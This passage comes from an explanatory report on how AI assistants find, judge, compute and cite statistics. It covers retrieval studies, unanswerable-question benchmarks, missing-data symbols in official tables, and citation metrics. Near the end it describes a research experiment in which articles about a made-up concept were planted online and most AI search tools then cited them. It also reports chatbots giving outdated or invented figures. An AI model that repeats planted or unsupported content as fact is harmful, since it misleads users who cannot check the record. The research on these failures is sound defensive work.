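The table's percentages for RAG and RIG measure different things, so they don't show that RAG is more accurate. For RIG, evaluators checked whether the figure was right for the user's question. For RAG, they compared each figure with the table that the system had retrieved, so a figure copied correctly from the wrong table could still pass. Gemini copied 99% of the figures correctly, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions it drew from them were accurate.

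RIG's main weakness was in choosing the statistic. In 21% to 27% of cases, Data Commons matched the question to the wrong figure, often a "somewhat related" one because it lacked the closest match. A user would see an official figure with a real source, but for a different measure. RIG can also get the period wrong. In one example, the model wrote that renewables "now" provide over 18.71% of the world's energy, but the footnote dated the figure to 2021.

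Both designs often found nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that Data Commons answered only 23% to 24% of the questions that the RIG models wrote. The rates calculated from their tables are higher, at 46% for the smaller model (366 figures for 793 questions) and 28% for the larger one (114 for 407). By either count, Data Commons returned no figure for more than half of the questions, most often because it didn't have the data.

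The study is small, and the researchers did much of the checking themselves, as they acknowledge. Even so, the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is encouraging. Without Data Commons, Gemini answered the same 101 questions with only 28 statistics, and 39% of them were accurate.

### Connecting any assistant to official data

DataGemma needed specially trained models. Since then, developers have mostly moved to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared connection that Anthropic created in 2024 and that any assistant can use. The owner of a dataset runs an *MCP server*, a program that passes an assistant's requests to the dataset's API and returns the results.

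*Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced an MCP server for Data Commons in September 2025. In February 2026, *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announced a free version that Google hosts, so users no longer had to run the server themselves. By August, Data Commons had grown to more than 400 billion data points, according to *Unifying public and private data* (Toor and Mathur, 2026).

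Statistical agencies have also adopted MCP. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* reports that the US Census Bureau has published an MCP server for some of its data. In October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis introduced a connector to FRED, its large collection of economic data, in *Connect your AI assistant to FRED*.

The United Nations now has its own data platform, built on Google's Data Commons software. Clubic's *L'ONU s'allie à Google pour préparer ses données mondiales* reports that 26 UN bodies have committed to using it and that the UN wants it to hold 80% of its statistical datasets by 2027. Clubic also describes a test in which UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, put more than 133,000 questions about global development to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, 21.2% of the answers were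 accurate. About three in five contained no usable number, usually because the model hedged. If UNICEF counted those as wrong, about half of the numbers the models gave were right. UNICEF repeated the questions two days later, and when a model gave a number both times, the two numbers matched only about half the time. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

These connections should help most with questions that models now answer from memory. It's less clear how often an assistant will use them to find the right series, which was RIG's weak point. Shah presents the Data Commons server as a way to reduce hallucinations but gives no measurements. Luke Keller, who leads the Census Bureau's work on AI, says of MCP, "It's not the answer. It's one of many answers."

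### When searching makes things worse

If no record exists, more searching can still turn up something that looks like an answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They put together 1,188 questions, half of them answerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. The unanswerable questions were about something unknown, left out necessary details or relied on a false premise. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" was paired with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

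Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. The tool searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, and each model could use it up to ten times per question. A response to an unanswerable question counted as correct if the model abstained, which included asking for clarification.

Search raised the average share of correct answers on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the average share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative changes, not percentage points.

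More than half of the average loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. Search helped most of these models much more than it hurt them. The more important finding for invented figures is that the models answered about half of the questions that had no answer, with or without search.

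Xie and colleagues also measured what the extra searching costs. Their metric, tokens per correctness, adds up the cost of all responses and divides it by the number of correct ones, including correct abstentions. The cost of one response is:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

As the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, overall accuracy increased from 57.4% to a peak of 60.9% with up to three searches, then levelled off. The cost per correct response, calculated with weights that roughly reflect commercial prices, kept rising, from about 720 to more than 9,100. Correct abstentions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

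The retrieved documents may explain why. When they only appeared to support an answer, six of the models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions. When every document indicated that the question had no answer, the same models abstained on 89% to 99%. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up 13% to 22% of search results, because people mostly write about what they know. For example, a museum publishes its attendance, but probably no one has written a page saying that it kept no count in 2008.

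This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, since obviously unanswerable questions may also attract more documents that say so. When Xie and colleagues added ten such documents per question to the collection, correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 percentage points. They suspect that the search tool ranked the new documents too low or that other documents outnumbered them. Putting examples of good abstentions in the instructions worked better, raising correct abstentions from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

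The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the questions don't ask for a number, so the exact rates may not apply to numerical questions or newer assistants. GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models tested, also graded the responses. A human checked 100 of its grades, all for its own responses to unanswerable questions, and agreed with 84. In ten of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had graded the response as an abstention and the human did not, so the true abstention rates may be somewhat lower.

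Databases can record what is missing more easily than documents can. The updated Data Commons software that Toor and Mathur describe includes an "availability API", which lists the variables and date ranges in a dataset without returning any values. If the museum's counts were in a service like this, an assistant could check the dates first, find that the series begins in 2010, and tell the user that the dataset has no count for 2008.

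## Judging whether the record answers the question

An assistant that has found a record on the right subject still has to decide whether it contains the answer. A *sufficient record* lets a reader answer the question without adding facts from elsewhere. Sufficiency is easy to misjudge because a table can cover the right place and year but lack the number the user wants.

### Nine questions for one table

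The table below is a fictional example that gives the number of visits to the three branches of a town library.

| Branch | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 41,200 | 43,900 | 44,100 |
| East | 18,500 | | 19,700 |
| South | 27,300 | 0 (closed) | 25,800 |

A user might ask any of these questions about it.

| Question | Does the table answer it? | What the table supports |
|---|---|---|
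| How many visits did North have in 2024? | Yes | 44,100 |
| How many visits did the branches have in total in 2022? | Yes, by addition | 87,000 |
| How many visits did East have in 2023? | No | The cell is blank |
| How many visits did South have in 2023? | Yes | 0, because the branch was closed |
| How many visits did West have in 2024? | No | There is no row for West |
| How many visits did North have in 2025? | No | The last year is 2024 |
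| How many unique visitors did North have in 2024? | No | No more than 44,100 |
| Why did North's visits rise in 2023? | No | They rose by 2,700 |
| Why did South's visits rise between 2022 and 2024? | The premise is false | They fell by 1,500 |

The blank cell is probably the most tempting place to invent a figure. East had 18,500 visits in 2022 and 19,700 in 2024, so the midpoint, 19,100, would look plausible for 2023. An assistant could give that number if it labeled it an estimate, but it can't report it as East's count.

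South's zero is a real answer, and the note explains it. An assistant that has learned to distrust odd values might decline to give it. That would be *over-abstention*, or declining to answer a question when the record contains the answer.

A West branch may exist even though the record has no row for it. It might have opened in 2025, or another organisation might run it. The user may also have the name wrong, in which case a list of the three branches would help more than a refusal.

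The question is about unique visitors, not visits, and one reader could account for 200 visits. Every visitor makes at least one visit, so North had at most 44,100 unique visitors. That limit hardly helps someone who wants to know whether the number was nearer 5,000 or 40,000.

The table also doesn't record why anything changed. An assistant might explain North's rise by saying that South's users went there while South was closed in 2023. This may be right, but North gained 200 visits when South reopened in 2024, which counts against the theory.

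The record answers the question about South's rise, though not as the user expects, because it shows that South's visits fell from 27,300 to 25,800. An assistant that explained the rise would be inventing both the rise and its cause.

### A total with a missing part

The total for 2023 is harder than any of these. It is 43,900 + E + 0, where E is the number of visits to East. Since E can't be negative, the table supports "at least 43,900" and nothing more exact.

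Spreadsheets and databases usually skip blank cells when they add up a column, so they would return 43,900. An assistant that reported this as the total would also imply that visits fell by 49.5% from 2022. If East had 19,000 visits, the fall was 27.7%. The table also doesn't support an average per branch, whether the blank is skipped (21,950 visits) or treated as zero (14,633).

"At least 43,900" is still enough to answer some questions. The library had more than 40,000 visits in 2023, but the table can't show whether it had more than 50,000. The table doesn't strictly prove that the total fell from 2022 to 2023, because the two totals would be equal if East had 43,100 visits in 2023. But that is more than twice East's count in either of the other years, so almost any reader would accept that the total fell. A safer comparison leaves East out of every year. North and South together had 68,500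 visits in 2022, 43,900 in 2023 and 69,900 in 2024.

Language models do poorly at this kind of judgment even when they can run code. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) damaged clean tables, for example by deleting values or adding implausible ones such as a resting heart rate of 220. With code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, but its performance dropped by 59% on the damaged ones.

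The RADAR answer key restores a missing value if it can be worked out from the rest of the table, such as a body mass index from a height and a weight. Otherwise it leaves out the row. Leaving out rows is sensible for an average taxi fare per mile, because a few missing rides in a long table barely change the average. For the library's total, the same rule would leave out East and give 43,900 again, without the "at least".

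Noticing a faulty value seems to be only part of the difficulty. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested three models on 154 of the RADAR questions. In one version, they labelled every faulty value that mattered and told the models to correct it or leave out the row. The labels changed accuracy only slightly, and the changes were too uncertain to mean much. In another, they gave the models tables that people had already repaired. When the models could run code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the labelled ones.

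The same researchers found that row order affects models' performance, although it doesn't change the right answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant faulty rows in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top of the table and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. A model might therefore detect or miss East's blank cell depending on where the row is. Some models also detect a gap but don't report it. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, report that most of the models they tested, mainly small ones, didn't sufficiently acknowledge missing values.

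### How agencies mark a missing figure

A blank cell can mean that nobody counted, that the count arrived late, or that the publisher is keeping it private. Sometimes the missing value can be worked out from other information. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) includes a taxi fare table with a blank for the rest-day evening fare, which by the company's rules is the same as the weekday fare of 7 RMB. Models that read the table directly inferred the fare, while systems that queried it with SQL didn't. The same reasoning would be wrong for the library, because nothing suggests that East's count carries over from one year to the next.

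Statistical agencies avoid the guesswork by using different marks for different kinds of gap in the data. The UK government's list is in the Analysis Function's *Using symbols and shorthand* (2022), guidance for anyone who publishes official tables. The US list here comes from the Census Bureau's *Economic Census Data Dictionary*, and the Brazilian list from *Conventions* (2026), a government key to symbols.

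| Meaning | UK | US Economic Census | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| True zero | 0 | - | - |
| Rounds to zero | [low] | Z or - | 0 |
| Not available | [x] | N | ... |
| Not applicable | [z] | X | .. |

The difference between a true zero and a rounded one can be large. UK migration statistics round numbers to the nearest thousand, so [low], which marks a number rounded to zero, can stand for as many as 499 people. "Not applicable" means a figure would make no sense, as with employment among children too young to work legally. The Analysis Function advises against "NA" because some people read it as "not applicable" and others as "not available".

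The agencies also use the same marks to mean different things. X means "not available" in Britain and "not applicable" in the US Economic Census. Z means "not applicable" in Britain and "rounds to zero" in the US. A plain 0 is a true zero in Britain, but in the Brazilian list it is a small number rounded down. An assistant therefore needs the key that came with the table, and can't rely on the convention most common in its training data.

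British guidance recommends putting the key above the table. That helps people, but splitting a document into passages can separate the key from the rows. Converting text to lower case would also lose a distinction in the US list, where a capital S marks an estimate that didn't meet the standard for publication and a small s marks one that is merely very uncertain.

A withheld figure is a special case because the agency has it but won't publish it. Britain marks confidential figures with [c]. The Census Bureau uses D when a number would expose an individual company's data, but still includes that number in higher-level totals. Suppose the library table had a D for East in 2023 and a printed total of 62,700. The total would still answer the question about all branches. A reader could also subtract the other branches from it to find that East had 18,800 visits, unless the publisher had withheld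 a second branch as well.

A symbol printed in place of a number can give part of the answer. When the Census Bureau withholds a business figure, it can print a letter for the range of employment instead, such as "a" for 0 to 19 employees. An assistant that treated every letter as a missing value would decline a question that the table partly answers.

### Three claims about absence

If an assistant replies "There is no figure for East in 2023", it could mean that its search found nothing, that the record doesn't contain the figure, or that nobody measured it. People often confuse these claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

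To report that a search found nothing, an assistant only needs to say where it looked, what it looked for and when. This is nearly always safe to say, but it implies very little about the world. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions in six languages that existing datasets had marked as unanswerable. Some were ordinary factual questions with answers on the web, marked unanswerable only because the search hadn't retrieved the right article.

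A person or program has to check the whole record, including its footnotes and any other sheets, before saying that it doesn't contain the figure. This takes a few seconds with the library table. With a 300-page report, checking only the few passages that a search returns isn't enough, because the figure might be in a passage that ranked too low to be returned. For a database, checking a list of the years and places it covers would be enough.

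An assistant also shouldn't answer "no" just because a record doesn't mention something. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) gives the example "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", which came with a text about the Nintendo 64 that never mentioned Australia. Annotators found 9% of the questions in one yes-or-no dataset and 13% in another to be unanswerable, although the original datasets answered every one of them yes or no.

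The claim that nobody measured something needs positive evidence, ideally from whoever would have measured it. For East, this could be a note from the library that the door counter was broken throughout 2023. Official tables sometimes include such evidence. For example, the Census Bureau's mark Q means that it didn't collect revenue at that level of detail for firms with several establishments. The mark applies only to the Census Bureau's own collection, but another organisation may have asked those firms.

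Other marks don't show whether a category is empty. In British statistics, [w] means that a survey recorded nobody in a category, either because the survey didn't reach anyone who belonged to it or because no such people exist. An assistant that reported [w] as "there are none" would be claiming more than the agency does.

### Defining and rating sufficiency

Much of the work on unanswerable questions goes back to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which added more than 50,000 of them to SQuAD, a popular test in which a system reads a paragraph and answers a question about it. Earlier datasets left out such questions or used automatically generated ones that were easy to spot. For the new version, SQuAD 2.0, people wrote the unanswerable questions to look like the answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one.

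*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out largely at Google, turned the idea into a definition for assistants that search. The text that the search supplies, called the *context*, is sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that text. "Plausible" here means that the answer is the right kind of thing, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born.

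The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so an assistant can use it to judge a context before knowing the answer. A context with a wrong answer, such as one of StateGlobe's made-up statistics, can therefore be sufficient.

The definition rules out filling gaps with likely guesses. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it would be if the text added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete or contradictory information is also insufficient, so the library table is insufficient for the exact total in 2023.

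To test whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand. They made the task hard by including contexts that were closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Given instructions and one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced labels that matched the human ones in 93.0% of cases. Its instructions were to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including any arithmetic and hidden assumptions, and to work through them before deciding.

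A simpler method, which checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the context, matched people's judgments 80.9% of the time. It would probably do worse on numbers, because the right digits can appear in a table under the wrong heading. It also only works if someone already knows the correct answer.

The researchers then had five models answer the 115 questions. These are the results for the 45.2% of pairs with insufficient context.

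| Model | Wrong answer | Abstained | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Each row is based on only about 52 pairs, so a gap of a few points between models means little. The effect of the context is clearer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on 3.2% of the questions with sufficient context and 36.5% of the others. Even with sufficient context, Gemma got a quarter of the questions wrong.

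On three larger question sets, the strongest models answered correctly far more often despite insufficient context. Joren and colleagues give the range as 35–62%, although their detailed results include 33.3% for Claude on questions about recent facts. They think the main reason is that the models had already learned many of the answers in training. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases the context contained one missing piece and the model supplied the rest from training, or the rater had wrongly labelled the context insufficient.

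A rule that an assistant should stay silent whenever the context is insufficient would lose many of these correct answers. That objection is weaker for figures, which are harder to guess and which a user can't check without a record. All of the models in the study date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. More recent tests with databases suggest that the problem persists.

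### Questions a database can't answer

Database errors are especially hard for users to notice. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) points out that a person who can't read the query can't tell a wrong total from a right one. Wu argues that a system that is right 85% of the time isn't much use to such a person if it can't indicate which answers are right.

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a question answerable if it leads to one valid query for the database's *schema*, the description of its tables and columns. A question can fail this test because it needs a column that doesn't exist, falls outside the database's subject, depends on taste or has several meanings.

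A schema shows some of these problems but not others. If the library's database has a column for visits and none for unique visitors, the model can detect this before it writes any SQL. It can't detect from the schema that East's count for 2023 is missing, because the column exists and only the value is absent. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when it tested Llama 3.3, an openly available model, on a cancer research database with 80 unanswerable questions, ten in each of eight categories. With the best instructions, the model identified nearly all of the questions about missing columns but only half of those about missing values. When several columns could fit a question, such as one about a gene's "score", it detected the ambiguity only three times in ten.

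Ten questions per category is very few. The instructions also included the most similar unanswerable questions from the same set of 80 as examples, which probably made the test easier. The difference between columns and values still makes sense, because the model could read the schema but not the data.

*LatentRefusal* describes a detector that runs before the model writes any SQL. It uses the model's internal values partway through processing to estimate whether the question is answerable. Across four benchmarks, its average F1 score was 88.5% with one small model and 88.8% with another. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of relevant cases that are found. The detector adds only about two milliseconds, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't usually have. For database questions, its input is the question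 and the schema, so it also couldn't detect a blank cell.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of these studies, started with 1,800 ordinary database questions and made a flawed version of each, usually by changing the question and sometimes the schema. It gave both versions to 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, with three sets of instructions. The first only asked for SQL. The second warned that the question might contain errors and told the model to check. The third stated that the question was flawed, which was false for the 1,800 originals.

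| Instruction | Flawed questions recognised | Original questions that got SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. When told in the instructions that the question was flawed, many models repeated this, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with the milder warning, detecting 70.6% of the flaws while writing SQL for 99.5% of the original questions.

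The models' ability to recognise flawed questions varied greatly with the type of flaw. With the milder warning, they recognised 97.2% of questions that contradicted themselves and 92.3% of those that contradicted the schema. They recognised 58.6% of questions that needed a missing table, column or link, and only 24.2% of ambiguous ones. In most of the failures that Lin and colleagues analysed, the model had added an assumption without stating it. For example, when a user asks about "person with id 5" and the database has no table of people, the model looks up an actor instead.

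Some of those assumptions may be harmless, and a user might prefer a sensible guess to a clarifying question. GPT-5.1 wrote the flaws to fit nine categories, so real users' mistakes may look different, although people checked most of the results.

Half of the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed, which is probably far more than in normal use. Half of the questions in the benchmark *TrustSQL* (2024) also have no answer, so a system that refuses every question scores 50. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. If the average rates from PremiseSQL applied to that product, a model given the milder warning would catch about 134 of the 200 flawed questions in every 1,000 and write no SQL for about 78 of the 800 good ones. A model told that every question is flawed would catch about 186 flawed questions but write no SQL for about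 382 good ones.

It also helps to know why a question can't be answered, because the remedy depends on the reason. In *EARS*, a study of a shop-data assistant at the e-commerce company Shopify, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) had annotators first check whether a question was ambiguous. The annotators judged whether the system could answer it only if the question was clear. If the system couldn't, they recorded whether the user had left out some information, the system lacked the function, or the question belonged with another part of the system. For example, a user can supply a missing year but can't add a missing column for unique visitors by rewording the question.

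Wu proposes taking the decision away from the language model. The model may help interpret the request, but ordinary software then compares it with a fixed list of question types the system can answer. If there is a match, the system states the question in plain language and the user confirms it before the software calculates anything. Otherwise, the system declines to answer. Wu calls this *structural abstention* because it doesn't depend on estimating the model's confidence. The drawback is that the system refuses any question its designers didn't foresee. Wu based the design on a system used in production at Apple but publishes no accuracy figures, so the design's benefits are hard to judge.

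A fixed list still doesn't solve the problem of East's blank cell, because "total visits in 2023" is a perfectly ordinary type of question. The software has to check the data as well, which it can do in the same query:

`SELECT SUM(visits), COUNT(visits), COUNT(*) FROM branch_visits WHERE year = 2023;`

For the library this returns 43,900, 2 and 3. Only two of the three rows have a value, so the sum is incomplete. If the database had no row for East in 2023, both counts would be 2 and the sum would look complete. To catch that, the software also needs a list of the branches that should be there.

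## Taking, computing and citing the figure

Once it has a sufficient record, a careful assistant copies the value with its unit, period and definition. It does any arithmetic in a tool and keeps the inputs. It gives the source and its date, then compares the finished sentence with the record.

### Copying more than the number

The information needed to interpret a figure in a table is spread over several places. In the museum's annual report, the cell for 2025 income contains only "612". The column heading gives the unit, thousands of pounds, and the row gives the year. A note at the back probably defines income, including whether it covers grants. A model that copies only the cell has to guess the unit, the year and the definition.

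Developers can reduce the guessing by having the model fill in a short form before it writes the answer. For the museum's 2023 attendance, the form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 41,300 |
| Unit | Visits |
| Period | January to December 2023 |
| Definition | Everyone who came in, with or without a ticket |
| Notes | Closed in January and February |
| Place in the record | Attendance table, row "2023", column "Visitors" |
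| Source and date | Annual report for 2025, published in March 2026 |

If the model leaves a field empty, the software can send it back to the record.

Attendance rose by 16.7% between 2023 and 2025, from 41,300 to 48,210, but according to the note about the closure, the museum was open for only ten months of 2023. Attendance per month of opening fell by 2.7%, from 4,130 to about 4,018. This comparison may make 2025 look worse than it was, since its average includes January and February, which are likely to be quiet months. An assistant that left out the note would report strong growth even if it copied both totals correctly.

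A program can also copy the digits for the model. The model writes a sentence with a gap and names the cell that holds the value, and the program fills the gap. This prevents copying errors such as 42,810 for 48,210, but it doesn't help if the model names the wrong cell.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a tool

Because a model generates digits as text, it can make arithmetic mistakes that a calculator wouldn't. With a tool, the model writes only the expression. A calculator or short program works it out and returns the result to the model's input. If a user asks how much the museum earned per visit in 2025, the expression is:

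`612 * 1000 / 48210`

The result is 12.694, or about £12.69. The factor of 1,000 comes from the column heading. Without it, the result would be just over one penny, and the calculator would not flag the error.

Tools also return more digits than the data can support. The report rounds income to the nearest thousand pounds, so the true income was between £611,500 and £612,500, which puts income per visit between £12.68 and £12.70. An assistant should therefore answer "about £12.70" rather than "£12.694".

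Rounding should come last. Income per visit rose by 1.6%, from £12.49 in 2024 to £12.69 in 2025. If the assistant rounded both amounts to whole pounds first, it would compare £12 with £13 and report a rise of 8.3%.

The expression and the forms for its inputs should stay with the answer, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and easily correct it. When the museum revised its 2025 count to 47,650, income per visit became £12.84, and a system that had kept the inputs could update the answer by changing one number. Keeping the inputs is even more useful when a model adds up figures from many documents, because it's easy to miss one or count it twice.

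The assistant should also check whether the publisher has already printed the derived figure. The publisher may have worked from unrounded data, so its version is usually better. If the two figures are very different, the assistant has probably misunderstood one of the inputs.

### Right arithmetic, wrong period

A calculator can't check whether its inputs cover the right dates. Full Fact, the UK fact-checking charity, gives an example in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark it runs, published in October 2026.

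Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, the test began in mid-July and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. If all five answered every question every day, they produced 7,700 answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's team wrote benchmark answers and annotated the chatbots' responses by hand. They used five criteria:

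- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

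One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber reports that most of the models answered correctly, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted July's arrivals from the total reported as of 1 August.

| Step | Number | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 14,526 | 1 January to 1 August |
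| Subtract July | 2,316 | 1 July to 31 July |
| Result | 12,210 | 1 January to 30 June, and 1 August |

The subtraction is correct, but the result includes one day too many. The right calculation is:

first half of 2026 = 14,526 − 2,316 − arrivals on 1 August

If 200 people arrived on 1 August, for example, the correct total would be 12,010 and Gemini's answer would be 1.7% too high. Few readers would notice an error of that size, and anyone who repeated the subtraction would get 12,210 too.

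Writing the period beside each number and subtracting the periods too reveals the mistake. Subtracting July from "1 January to 1 August" leaves 1 August as a stray day. A program can do this check if the model has recorded each input's start and end dates. A total as of 30 June would have made the subtraction unnecessary. TRT Haber says that, on some questions, models calculated wrong figures themselves when they could have cited official statistics.

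### Right number, wrong date

A copied figure can also be wrong because it is out of date. When Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive to live on, several chatbots said £8.86 a week. The rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year before the test began. TRT Haber reports that Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current in some answers. The old rate is 11% lower than the new one, a difference of about £57 over a year.

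"The rate was £8.86 until June 2025" would have been correct. An old web page usually has no notice that a newer one exists, so an assistant can copy a rate exactly from a page that was right when it was written and still be wrong. For rates, fees and deadlines, the assistant therefore has to look for the latest version and give the date from which it applies. If it can't find a date, it should say so.

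Asking every day also showed that some answers changed from day to day. Several models correctly said on some days that England last won a major football tournament in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on other days. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A test that asked each question once could have recorded the same model as right or wrong depending on the day.

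Full Fact also found that the models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and that none repeated the main false claims behind some of the more sensitive topics. Besides the outdated figures, a common weakness was presenting a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Twenty-two questions can show how assistants get figures wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, called on AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. OpenAI replied that improving factual accuracy was a main focus and that its newer models continue to reduce errors.

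Chatbots make similar mistakes with voting deadlines in the United States. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study of seven major chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as by making them miss a deadline. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

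Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of the voting questions, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared the API with the website and found similar results.

That objection applies to other tests too. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which models made dozens of major errors when they assessed false claims. Full Fact also used APIs for that trial, and acknowledged that it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online. An app may use a different model, or the same model with a different search tool, so API error rates are only a rough guide to what users see.

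### What a citation can fail to do

A citation lets a reader find the record and check the figure. A useful citation gives the publisher, title, date and place in the document, since a reader who has only a link to a 300-page report must search for the figure.

Some citations contain a title or web address that the model invented. A program can detect these by opening every link and searching for every title.

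A more troublesome citation leads to a real page that doesn't support the claim. The page may cover the same subject and contain many numbers, but not the one in the answer. Or it may support only part of the sentence. For example, a report that gives 48,210 visitors for 2025 doesn't support "a record 48,210 people visited in 2025" unless it also says this was a record. Someone has to read the page to find such errors.

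A citation can also support a claim that the model didn't get from the cited source. The model may produce a figure from training, and the system then finds a page that agrees with it and adds a link. Readers can still check the figure, so this may do no harm in a single answer, but it makes the system less dependable. If the museum corrects its count, a model that reads the report will give the new number, while one that answers from training will probably keep giving the old one.

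Developers can test whether a model takes its figure from a report by changing the report. They replace 48,210 with 47,210 in a private copy and ask the question again. If the answer is still 48,210, the model isn't using the report. A single changed answer doesn't prove that the model always uses it, so they would need to repeat the test with many figures.

Links alone are weak evidence of what a model used. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes an experiment by researchers at Fudan University. They checked that none of ten AI search tools could give an informative answer about a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", then posted articles about it online. The articles included made-up names and numbers that the researchers could recognise if they appeared in an answer. Within a week, eight of the ten tools had cited the articles.

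The table gives the results for the four tools that mainly search the English-language web, counted from the first day each one cited a post.

| Tool | Answers that linked to a post | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | None |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 10% |

In 13 answers, Perplexity linked to the posts without repeating any of the planted details. A reader can't tell from the link whether Perplexity used the posts' general description of the idea or very little of what they said.

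The tools cited far less of what the researchers posted about a made-up keyboard and the future of junior programmers. The invented concept may have been an easy case because there were no other pages about it.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers often measure citation quality with two percentages. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support whose citations support them. Studies differ in the details, such as whether partial support counts.

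Suppose an assistant gives this answer about the museum:

| Statement | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The museum had 48,210 visitors in 2025. | Annual report | Yes |
| That was 7.4% more than in 2024. | Annual report | Yes, by calculation |
| It sold 31,640 tickets in 2025. | Annual report | Yes |
| Its income in 2025 was £612,000. | Page with opening hours | No |
| It is the most visited museum in the county. | None | No source given |

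Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60%.

A test that reports only precision favours assistants that cite rarely, because an assistant can raise its precision without helping the reader. If the assistant deleted the link to the opening hours, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% and the income figure would still have no source. If it replaced that link with a citation of the annual report for the income figure, precision would also be 100%, and recall would rise to 80%.

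Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The income figure is correct but its citation fails, while an accurately quoted StateGlobe statistic would pass. The percentages also count every statement equally, although a user who asked about attendance may not care about the county ranking.

### How often sourcing fails in news answers

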